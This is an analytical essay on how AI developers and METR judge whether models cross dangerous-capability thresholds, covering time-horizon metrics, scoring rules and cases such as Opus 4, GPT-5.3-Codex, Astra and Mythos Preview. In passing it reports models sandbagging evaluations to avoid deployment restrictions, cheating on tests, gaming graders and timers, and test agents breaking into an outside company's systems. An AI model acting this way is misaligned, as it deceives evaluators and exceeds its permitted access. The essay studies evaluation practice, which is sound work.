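*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon. METR has few tasks that long, and many of their human completion times are estimates. When METR released its current task set in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks (METR, 2026). The interval for the previous model, Opus 4.5, was also wide, from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes around an estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes.

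METR's curve is also sensitive to failures on very easy tasks. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results had improved. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Leaving out the tasks METR has made public cut Opus 4.6's 50% horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because of a few machine learning tasks on which the model did very well.

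The human completion times add further error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in each version of the analysis. Horizons are therefore much better for tracking progress over years than for deciding whether one model has crossed a threshold.

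METR's test is nearly too easy to measure newer models. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart, with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks take people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. A month later METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks. Its 50% horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered none of these figures robust. The definition of success changed the result more than twentyfold, so evaluators need to settle that definition before they decide what average success rate to require.

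METR doesn't publish horizons at 99% reliability, although many people who might delegate work to an agent would want that. The METR researcher estimates that measuring one would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length, more than the whole set now contains. Much less than 1% of the tasks could be faulty. If 2% were impossible because of mistakes in the test, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would be zero.

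### Ord's constant chance of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve that gives an estimate at any level of reliability. Suppose that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in the time a human would need. Its chance of success then halves over each further stretch of a fixed length, much as a radioactive sample does over its half-life. That length is the 50% horizon, T₅₀:

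P(success) = 0.5^(t/T₅₀)

The horizon at a success probability p is ln(p)/ln(0.5) times the 50% horizon, T₅₀. The 80% horizon is therefore 0.32 times the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh of it and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Adding another nine to the required success rate, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by about ten. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

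Ord's explanation is that long tasks consist of many smaller ones, and failing any of them means failing the whole task. The calculation for the 32 steps of The Last Ones uses the same reasoning. If Ord is right, agents are bad at recovering from mistakes, and they will become highly reliable at long tasks well after they first succeed at them.

In METR's early data, which Ord used, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was a quarter of its 50% horizon. Ord considered this close enough to the predicted third, but the gap has since grown.

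| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | 80% horizon on Ord's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 | 19 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.18 | 44 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | 0.10 | about 3 h 50 min |

The Opus 4.6 figures come from a newer set of tasks and a corrected fitting method, so the rows are not strictly comparable. The curve for Opus 4.6 may also exaggerate the gap. The largest corrections METR found for recent models were 35% down at one end and 100% up at the other. Applying them would raise Opus 4.6's ratio to about 0.3, almost exactly what Ord's model predicts.

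Ord also pointed out that each task could have a constant failure rate even if the average across tasks does not. If some tasks are riskier per minute than others, the combined curve drops quickly at first, as the agent fails the risky ones, and then levels off. GPT-5 always solved some tasks and never solved others, which suggests that tasks differ in this way.

People seem to do better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. In METR's data, they succeeded at about half of the tasks that take 90 minutes and more than 20% of those that take 12 hours. Ord gives the constant-rate prediction for 12 hours as 6.25%, but his formula gives 0.4%. This may be because people are better at noticing and correcting mistakes, although pooling results from people of different ability would also make the success rate fall more slowly as tasks get longer.

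The human results also matter for setting the required success rate. If a threshold describes a model that can match an expert, it makes little sense to demand 98% on tasks that experts often fail. METR's researcher warns that many people failed for reasons unrelated to the task, so the human results probably understate what experts can do.

Ord's curve and METR's differ only moderately at an 80% success rate, but much more at higher rates. For Opus 4.6, Ord's model puts the 99% horizon at about ten minutes, while extending METR's fitted curve gives about 20 seconds. A developer who wanted to set a threshold at 99% would have no good way to tell which estimate was more accurate.

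### Success on real work

Averages on tidy test tasks can also differ greatly from averages on the work that a threshold describes. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how coding agents performed inside the company. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours on their own. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs finished models. An overall average for "research engineering" would depend heavily on how much of each kind of work it included.

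Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared figures from OpenAI and Google with forecasts based on METR's chart. A projection from other benchmark scores gave the leading models an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026. Naam calculated that this was 133 times the horizon on real work inside OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about nine minutes). The 26.7-hour figure is extrapolated beyond the range that METR can measure, so error in the projection probably explains some of the gap.

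Naam also discusses the objection that some of the tasks inside the companies may be impossible. This would matter a great deal at an 80% success rate, because if a quarter of the tasks of a given length had no solution, no agent could succeed at more than 75% of them. But researchers do give agents unclear or hopeless tasks, and a threshold that describes replacing an engineer has to allow for them in some way.

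### Retries and checking

The main objection to the average rule is that people who can recognise a good result can rerun an unreliable agent until it produces one. An agent with a 30% pass rate has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 11 independent runs, so the agent and its checker together would look like a reliable system from the outside.

Irregular's tests of GPT-5.2-Codex show that failed runs may cost little. On the challenges the model solved, the cost per success averaged $5.90 for finding and exploiting flaws, $17.90 for evading detection and $32.80 for simulated network attacks. These figures are the total cost of all runs, including failed ones, divided by the number of successful runs. An attacker who cared only about computing costs would hardly mind a pass rate of 50%.

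Everything then depends on the checker. Suppose it accepts every correct result and also a fraction b of the wrong ones, and the user stops at the first result it accepts. The probability that this result is correct is

p / (p + (1 − p) × b)

If an agent succeeds on 30% of its runs and a checker accepts all of its correct results and one in ten of its wrong ones, 81% of the accepted results will be correct. If the agent succeeds on only 5% of runs, that figure falls to 34%. For 98% of accepted results to be correct at the 30% success rate, the checker must accept fewer than one wrong result in a hundred. Checking a captured flag easily meets that standard, but checking a research finding usually doesn't, because it can take as much skill as producing the finding. METR's researcher similarly argues that some tasks that are hard to verify and have serious consequences if done wrong are worth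 automating only at success rates of 98% or more.

Retries also don't help with tasks that an agent always fails. On the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, sometimes succeeded at another third, and failed the rest every time. More attempts and perfect checking could therefore have raised its success rate from roughly half to about two-thirds, or a little higher if further runs had solved some of the tasks it had always failed.

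In live operations, a failed attempt can give the attacker away, and no checker can remove that risk because it rejects a result only after the agent has acted. The objection is much stronger for work that an attacker can do in private, such as searching a copy of a program for flaws.

An evaluator could accept the objection and still use the average rule by measuring the whole system. Each run would then include every retry and check that a user could realistically make, and the pass rate would be the share of runs that end in a correct result. The agent with a 30% pass rate would then score 98% where checking is easy and 11 tries are harmless, but would stay at 30% where only one attempt is possible.

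## The view that failing to rule out the capability is enough

A more cautious approach requires stronger safeguards unless the developer has shown, with enough confidence, that the model lacks the capability. Mixed results rarely show that, so a model that succeeds on some runs and fails on others gets the safeguards while testing continues.

People who take this view think tests are more likely to underestimate a model than to overestimate it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which defines the company's High and Critical thresholds, treats any one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model might do in real use. Overestimating a model is also easier to correct than underestimating it, because a developer can remove safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary but can't undo an attack that its model has already helped with.

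Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which the company revised the following February in *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), contained the clearest written version of the rule. To keep a notably more capable model under its ordinary safeguards, Anthropic had to identify the most likely ways of misusing the model, give strong test evidence that it lacked the necessary skills, show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources couldn't get useful help from it, and forecast whether its results would improve before the next round of tests. If Anthropic couldn't make this case, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold".

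### Safeguards without a success

A developer who has to rule the capability out may need to act without seeing a single success, which the one-success rule never requires. A model with a 10% pass rate on a threshold task would fail ten runs in a row 35% of the time, so ten failures are fairly weak evidence that a model can't do the task. They are weaker still if the model refused to try, lacked a tool it needed or was still making progress when its budget ran out. The table shows whether a developer would need stronger safeguards under each view.

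| Result of ten runs | One-success rule | Average rule with a 50% cutoff | Capability must be ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| No successes in a thorough test | No | No | No, if ten failures are convincing enough |
| No successes in a weak test | No | No | Yes |
| Three successes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Eight successes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The usual way to rule out a dangerous capability is to find something easier that the model can't do. Anthropic's 2025 policy let the company rule out both of its AI research thresholds by showing that a model couldn't complete a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours. A model that fails at those tasks can't replace a researcher. Once a model passes them, the developer can no longer use this argument to show that the model is below the threshold, but it hasn't proved that the model is above it, because the model may still be a long way from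 replacing a researcher.

Ruling out a capability also depends on whether the model tried on the tests. OpenAI counts refusals on its biology tests as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, so that refusals don't hide an ability. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the evaluation company Apollo Research found that the model sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry. In some cases it reasoned about avoiding restrictions on its deployment. When this happens, OpenAI's framework calls for either better elicitation or a conservative upper estimate of what the model could have scored.

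### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic applied the rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Its policy required ASL-3 for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2025) that it had not determined whether Opus 4 had crossed this threshold but could not clearly rule it out. It released Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, under the ordinary ASL-2 protections.

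In one of the main tests, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The control group scored 25% on average, the group with Sonnet 4 scored 42% and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%.

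| Test | Anthropic's cutoffs | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial, score relative to the control group | Acceptable up to 2.8 times, significant added risk from 5 times | 2.53 | 1.70 |
| Virology task 1, best of five runs | Ruled out below 0.50, ruled in above 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Virology task 2, pass@5 | Ruled out below 0.50, ruled in above 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.635 |
| Knowledge questions answered at least as well as experts | More than 80%, or 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |

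Opus 4 exceeded the upper cutoff on only one of these tests. In the planning trial it was within the range Anthropic considered acceptable, and every participant made critical errors. But Anthropic thought the model's ratio of 2.53 was too close to 2.8 to rule the capability out. That caution is reasonable because the trial was small, and the averages for Opus 4 and the control group each had a margin of 13 percentage points. If both were off by their full margins in opposite directions, the true ratio could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3.

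The same arithmetic gives Sonnet 4 a range from 0.8 to 4.4, which also extends past 2.8. Both of its virology scores were in the middle zone, where Anthropic's rules called for more evaluation. A strict reader of the numbers might therefore have put Sonnet 4 under ASL-3 too. The test scores alone didn't settle the question. Anthropic judged that it could rule the capability out based on several kinds of evidence, including the finding by Deloitte's experts that Sonnet 4 was similar to its predecessor and clearly weaker than Opus 4.

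A developer who wants to rule out a capability still has to choose between best and average scores. Anthropic credited both models with their best results on the virology tasks. It preferred the mean for a set of hard questions about engineering harmless organisms, which it used as weak evidence about a higher threshold. It reasoned that an attacker with several answers would have no way to tell which was right. Opus 4 averaged 0.45 on these questions but scored 0.81 when Anthropic took the best of 30 answers to each. The average was close to the 0.41 of an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, so it supported ruling out the higher threshold more strongly than the best-of-30 score would have.

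Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes two sets of safeguards that came with ASL-3. In the first, separate AI models screen what users send and what Claude writes, and block a narrow range of material related to biological weapons. Anthropic also paid outsiders to find ways round the screening and offered exemptions to organisations it had vetted. The second set protects the model's weights with more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights.

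Anthropic had another reason for these protections besides the test results. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, it had already decided to use them on its next leading model, whether or not it had established they were necessary, so that it could practise and improve them before it had to rely on them. It said it might remove them if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

### GPT-5.3-Codex

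OpenAI first applied its High safeguards for cybersecurity to GPT-5.3-Codex, which it released on 5 February 2026. It said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached the threshold but was treating it as High because it could not rule that out. Two months earlier, it had decided that GPT-5.2-Codex was too inconsistent to be rated High.

The decision relied on what OpenAI calls canary thresholds, which are scores on its three cyber tests that signal a model may be High. OpenAI treats excellent results on all three tests as necessary but not sufficient for High, so a model that misses any of the thresholds is probably not High. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach all three, which left OpenAI without grounds for ruling out High.

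GPT-5.3-Codex matched its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on the professional hacking challenges and scored 90% to its predecessor's 87% on CVE-Bench, the test of consistency. CVE-Bench had three runs at each of 34 tasks, so the gap is about three more successes in 102 runs, which could easily be luck. The clear improvement was on the cyber ranges, where GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of 15 scenarios and GPT-5.2-Codex passed eight. OpenAI gives no figures for the canary thresholds, so an outsider can't tell which test changed the verdict. If it was CVE-Bench, the verdict may have depended on a handful of runs.

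Irregular, the security company that had tested GPT-5.2-Codex, found less reason for concern. Like the older model, GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of Irregular's multi-stage attack challenges. It succeeded in 86% of simulated network attacks, compared with 68% for GPT-5.2-Codex, but was about level with the older model at finding flaws and evading detection. Irregular had reported 79% for GPT-5.2-Codex in network attacks in December, so the older model's score fell 11 points when it was tested again, possibly because the challenges or the set-up had changed. OpenAI did not consider the failures on multi-stage attacks enough to rule out High.

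The safeguards included training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring conversations and tracking each account's risky behaviour. People who often used the riskier functions had to verify their identity to keep access to them. OpenAI's blog post on the release was worded as cautiously as its system card. But in a post on X quoted by Fortune (2026), the chief executive, Sam Altman, called GPT-5.3-Codex the company's first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity.

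### Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached Critical in cybersecurity. It had concluded this the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. A provisional finding of Critical was much more disruptive than one of High, because the 2025 framework calls for a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

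OpenAI introduced stricter security controls for Astra, such as isolated test environments and stronger protection of the weights, and paused only the internal work with the model that didn't yet meet them. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company required new alignment tests before wider internal use, and human reviewers could stop work that the monitors flagged.

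Further testing settled the question in 25 days. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, reported that Astra had scored 100% on a public benchmark for exploiting known flaws. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous leading model, and found two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra found unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks, and OpenAI concluded that the model was Critical.

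This evidence is much stronger than the evidence for GPT-5.3-Codex, because the model did some of what the threshold describes. But the threshold refers to unknown flaws in many hardened systems, and the expert tests that OpenAI described involved only two. OpenAI gave no pass rates for those tests. A few verified successes may be more informative than an average for this kind of attack, since an attacker can search for a flaw in private and then use it repeatedly.

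OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and its release while it strengthened the safeguards, but the provisional finding did not cause all of the delay. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks after agents taking a cyber test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August, once it met the new security requirements.

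Astra came out on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and planned to give defenders wider access later. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The time OpenAI spent on safeguards would have been useful even if further tests had put Astra below Critical, because Astra was still better at hacking than any model OpenAI had previously released.

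### A threshold met on expected progress

Anthropic went further in November 2026, when it announced that it had met a threshold before any of its models had reached it. The threshold concerns AI speeding up AI research, and one way to meet it is for AI to help double the pace at which the company's models improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock-market filing of 10 November in which Anthropic based its decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and explicitly not on what it had observed from current models. The day before the filing, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

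The policy allows this because the threshold applies if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling. Zinner explains that expectations matter because benchmark scores show faster progress only after the research behind it has happened, so a company that waits for the scores will act late. The existing evidence was also close to the threshold. Anthropic's August risk report had put the acceleration below a factor of two, but METR, which saw the full report, calculated from the company's figures that the factor was 1.97. METR thought that Anthropic might have crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the researchers involved leaned against that conclusion.

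Forecasts are harder for outsiders to check than test results. The filing didn't specify which future models Anthropic had in mind, or how much acceleration it expected from them and when. METR had seen forecasts for future models, but Anthropic's redactions kept METR from sharing them. Anthropic also wrote that it was still evaluating the practical implications. Its policy sets out plans for this stage, including recording critical AI development work and using AI to look for security threats from staff and AI systems.

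### When no capable model can be ruled out

If models keep improving, a developer may become unable to rule out the capability for any new model. Developers rule out a capability by finding an easier task that the model can't do, and eventually the model can do every task they know how to test. This had already happened on one of Anthropic's virology tests in May 2025, when all three models compared, including the older Sonnet 3.7, beat the experts' average score. A discussion on Wunan's page on the forum LessWrong raised the same problem about an Anthropic system card. The card described all the company's tests of AI research ability as close to saturation, so they offered little evidence against a dramatic acceleration.

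OpenAI's decisions also suggest that a threshold can stop distinguishing between new models. After GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI extended its High cyber safeguards to GPT-5.4 Thinking, the first of its general-purpose models to have them, and later to the GPT-5.6 models. If every new model gets the same safeguards regardless of its results, testing for that threshold no longer serves much purpose.

Published decisions show that the rule can still distinguish between models. Anthropic could rule out the need for ASL-3 for Sonnet 4 but not for Opus 4, and it ruled out the next level, ASL-4, for Opus 4. OpenAI ruled out High in AI self-improvement for GPT-5.3-Codex while treating the model as High in cybersecurity and biology. On OpenAI's two tests of self-improvement, that model did about as well as GPT-5.2-Codex or slightly worse. When a lower threshold no longer separates new models, a higher one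 may, as Critical did for GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra.

If every leading model has the capability, it may also be correct to put them all over the threshold. The objection is more serious when a model gets the safeguards only because nobody has built a good enough test. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic warned of a possibly long period in which models were not demonstrably close to a threshold but it still couldn't rule out the risk. The obvious remedy is harder tests, such as OpenAI's new set of 20 flaws for Astra. Developers also need to state how much confidence they require, because no amount of testing can make them certain that a model lacks a capability.

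### False alarms and unfinished measurement

Unnecessary safeguards particularly burden people who defend networks, because defenders look for the same flaws as attackers. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at first than it ultimately intends, and warned that they might interrupt legitimate work, including some with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Identity checks and early access for selected testers reduce this burden for defenders the company accepts, but do little for those still waiting to be accepted.

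False alarms do less harm when the safeguards they trigger are narrow. Anthropic's ASL-3 screening initially covered only biological weapons, and the company expected it to affect little ordinary use. A developer may therefore accept many false alarms to avoid one miss when the safeguards are cheap and narrow, but fewer when the safeguards stop important work. The rule is hardest on developers who want to publish a model's weights. They can't screen or monitor what people do with the copies, so being unable to rule out a capability may mean not publishing at all. OpenAI ran a worst-case study of gpt-oss to try to rule out High capability before publishing the weights.

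A developer might also use the rule to avoid finding out what its model can do. Once it has built the safeguards, it can apply them to each new model and write that it can't rule the capability out, without investigating further. Readers may then struggle to tell what the developer has decided. A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked how a model that had reached ASL-3 differed from one that Anthropic was treating as if it had. The commenter wondered whether the provisional label meant that Anthropic had not technically broken an earlier commitment.

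Anthropic's 2025 policy partly dealt with this. Whenever the company couldn't rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, the policy required a further assessment to confirm that the model didn't need the next level of safeguards. That kept some testing going, but it didn't oblige Anthropic to settle whether the model had crossed the original threshold. The burden of the safeguards may be a better incentive. OpenAI had good reason to find out quickly whether Astra was Critical, because the answer affected the model's training and release date. It had much less reason to settle whether GPT-5.3-Codex was High, since it could release that model with the safeguards either way.

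Expensive safeguards can also tempt a developer to rule out a capability on weak evidence, and outside review is the best check on that. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a survey about how people used the models. METR thought the survey revealed little about the overall risk because of its sample size, its wording and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

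## The view that no single score should decide

Some people think no scoring rule should settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. They want decision-makers to weigh the scores alongside expert opinion, evidence from real use and transcripts of the runs, which record what the model wrote and what its tools returned. They argue that a threshold task resembles the real threat too loosely for its pass rate to decide the question alone. A model might do well on the task and still fail against a defended network, or do badly because of some quirk of the test.

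Many tests have also become too easy. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview ten runs at each of 35 hacking challenges from a public set called Cybench, and the model solved every challenge every time. The company was alarmed by the model's work on real software, where it found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic limited access to the model because of those findings, not because of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

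A pass mark can also suggest more precision than a test has. On one long virology task, Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 as notable. Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.79. Claude Opus 4, a much weaker model from the year before, had scored 0.83, though that was its best of five runs and Anthropic may have scored the later models differently. A strict cutoff at 0.80 would put the oldest and newest of these models above the line and Opus 4.6 below it.

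### Version 3 of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic moved some way towards this view in February 2026. The previous version of its policy required a yes-or-no answer on whether each model needed stronger safeguards.

In a post explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its pre-set levels were "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing them was not strong evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

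Version 3 keeps the thresholds and still requires Anthropic to say whether it thinks a model has crossed them. Every three to six months, Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report that estimates the risk remaining after safeguards and explains whether the models' benefits justify it. The policy doesn't list the tests Anthropic will use for this judgment. Anthropic had already stopped naming tests in advance in 2024, because tests chosen early may miss new risks or be stricter than the danger warrants.

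The change also affects what happens after a verdict. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that the old policy implied Anthropic would pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place, and the new one doesn't. They say one reason for the revision was that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that it had crossed a high threshold, because crossing one would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. The new policy weakens that incentive, but it also commits Anthropic to less after it declares a crossing.

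### How Anthropic judged Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview was the first model with a system card under version 3 of the policy. The policy has one threshold for helping people with basic training make known biological or chemical weapons, and a higher one for helping more capable groups make new weapons far deadlier than COVID-19. The evidence on the model's biology capabilities was mixed.

| Test | Result that Anthropic would consider notable | Mythos Preview |
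|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.94 |
| Experts' ratings of the model's help, from 0 to 4 | Median of 2 for known weapons; a third of experts giving 4 for new ones | Median of 2; no expert gave 4 |
| Biologists writing a laboratory protocol with the model | Fewer than 1.8 critical errors on average, out of 18 | 4.3 |
| Biologists planning a catastrophic scenario with the model | One credible plan that owed much to the model | None |
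| Designing RNA sequences | Average above the 75th percentile of human participants; above the best participant | Above the 75th percentile but below the best |

Anthropic found it hard to say whether the model had crossed the threshold for known weapons, but the answer mattered less because it applied strong safeguards anyway. Anthropic judged the model to be below the threshold for new weapons, mainly because experts found it weak at original research and poor at telling workable plans from unworkable ones.

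The protocol trial shows why relying on any one of these results would be unwise. People using Mythos Preview made fewer critical errors on average than people using Opus 4.6, who averaged 6.6. But people using the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6. Each group had only 10 to 12 people, and the Opus 4.5 group had four days instead of three, so either chance or the extra day could explain why it made fewer errors than the Opus 4.6 group.

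Anthropic had to decide whether Mythos Preview could double the pace of progress in AI research. The model did so well on the company's automated research tasks that they no longer helped to rule this out. In a survey of 18 staff, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had a 50% chance of doing so after three more months of work on its tools. Anthropic also combined many benchmarks into an index, which suggested that its models had recently been improving between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on when the speed-up was assumed to have begun.

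Most of that range is above two, but only acceleration caused by AI counts towards the threshold. Anthropic interviewed the people behind the recent advances and concluded that AI had not helped them much. It acknowledged that this was its most direct evidence and also the hardest to make public.

Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Anthropic calculated that they would need a gain roughly ten times larger to double the pace of progress, partly because testing new ideas also takes computing power. If the pace rises as a fixed power of productivity, and a 40-fold gain doubles it, then a fourfold gain would multiply it by only about 1.3. That would be well short of the threshold, but the calculation depends on the staff's guesses about their own productivity.

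Anthropic put the model below the threshold mainly because staff had used it extensively and it did not seem close to replacing researchers and engineers, especially senior ones. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, made this qualitative judgement. Anthropic was less confident in the conclusion than it had been for any earlier model. The conclusion may well have been right, but nobody outside the company could repeat the assessment.

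Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) has no pass mark for the risk that the model might act against the company's wishes. The company considered how likely the model was to attempt something harmful and whether the attempt would get past its monitoring and security. It rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". Later that year, Anthropic raised its rating from very low to low in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, saying that disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. A pass rate on those tests might not have reflected that behaviour.

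### Who decides

When a decision depends on weighing evidence instead of counting successes, it matters a great deal who does the weighing. At Anthropic, in-house experts draft the Risk Report and separate internal reviewers look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make the final decision and share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board. The board and the trust have to approve the report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

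OpenAI's leadership and its Safety Advisory Group decided that GPT-5.2-Codex was below High, under a policy that treats excellent scores as necessary but not sufficient for that rating. Google's cybersecurity experts decided how to interpret Gemini 3 Pro's early warning. They all worked for the company whose model they were judging.

### Reading the transcripts

A score of three in ten doesn't show why the other seven runs failed. The model may have refused, its tools may have crashed, or it may have missed by a single step. A crash is no evidence about the model's ability, and a refusal is only weak evidence if users could get round the refusal. A near miss suggests that a slightly better model or set-up would succeed.

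Outside testers gave Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning problem with five key insights to discover. Anthropic reports that the model came close, finding four in the limited time available, while Opus 4.6 found two. A pass-or-fail score would have counted both as failures. The researchers who wrote the problem read the runs and found that Mythos Preview tested hypotheses and fixed its own errors competently, but also drew overconfident conclusions and misjudged which of its ideas were good.

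Transcripts can also show that a model failed on purpose, as GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes did. Those failures would have looked like an ordinary lack of skill from the score alone.

Anthropic's software checks every transcript from its AI research tests for tool errors, faulty environments, refusals and cheating. In Mythos Preview's runs, it found two kinds of cheating Anthropic hadn't seen before on these tests. In one, the model moved its computation outside the part of the program the test timed. In the other, it trained a forecasting model on the data the grader would use. Anthropic excluded the flagged runs, and people checked all the top-scoring runs.

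Mistakes in a test can make a model look worse too. Anthropic found that it had marked some correct Cybench answers as wrong, so some of the scores it had published for older models needed correcting. A bug had also limited Opus 4.6 to a fifth of the text it could take in at once. Anthropic reran those tests, and the new scores didn't change its earlier verdicts.

A score can overstate a model's skill even when its successes are genuine. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 250 runs at exploiting flaws in an old version of the Firefox browser, starting from 50 different crashes. Almost every successful run used the same two flaws, which Mozilla has since fixed, so a high pass rate did not show that the model could exploit 50 different flaws. When Anthropic removed those two and tested again, Mythos Preview still did better than older models. It could exploit four flaws in all, while Opus 4.6 could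 exploit one.

Best-of scores especially need this kind of check. While trying to speed up a piece of code, Mythos Preview ran about 160 extra experiments, many of which reran identical code to get a lucky measurement. It recorded 7.473 microseconds as a new best when the typical time was about 7.58. A rule that credits the best result would have counted this as a 1.4% improvement, although the code hadn't changed.

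Reading transcripts gives evaluators a new way to bias a score, because they must decide which runs to discard or reclassify. Suppose a model succeeds in three of ten runs. An evaluator who checks only the failures and discards four for technical faults raises the pass rate to 50%. Checking only the successes and reclassifying two as cheating would instead lower it to 10%. Evaluators should therefore apply the same checks to successes and failures, and report the score before and after those checks.

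The transcripts may also mislead. Anthropic said that late in its testing of Mythos Preview, it found oversights that had put it at risk of overestimating how well it could monitor a model by reading its reasoning. If a model doesn't write down its real reasons, even a careful reader can mistake deliberate failure for inability.

### Conclusions without an explanation

Critics complain that developers' reports list results and then state a conclusion without connecting the two. When OpenAI released o3 in 2025, it wrote that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. o3 matched or beat human experts on three of the four biology tests in the report, and OpenAI considered the fourth nearly too easy to be useful. OpenAI still placed o3 below its High threshold, without explaining what result would have led to a different decision.

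Google concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not "consistently or completely" help people past the main obstacles to making such weapons. It gave results from six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison, and didn't say how often a model would have to help for its help to count as consistent.

Anthropic's February 2026 report on AI research had a more basic fault. METR found that Anthropic had counted one person's missing answer to a survey question as a no. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion based on the report alone. Other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6, led METR to agree that the risk was very low.

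Discretion also lets a developer choose the reading it prefers. For example, the public version of Anthropic's August risk report put the speed-up from AI below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate only just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher, although Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. The public statement matched the central estimate but left out how close it was to two.

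Something similar happened with the wording of the threshold for new weapons, which concerns models that can "significantly help" certain groups. In Mythos Preview's system card, Anthropic conceded that on a very literal reading this model and many others already did, simply by making people more productive. It said it had meant much greater help and would probably revise the wording. That interpretation is sensible, but Anthropic set it out in the same document as the results it was interpreting.

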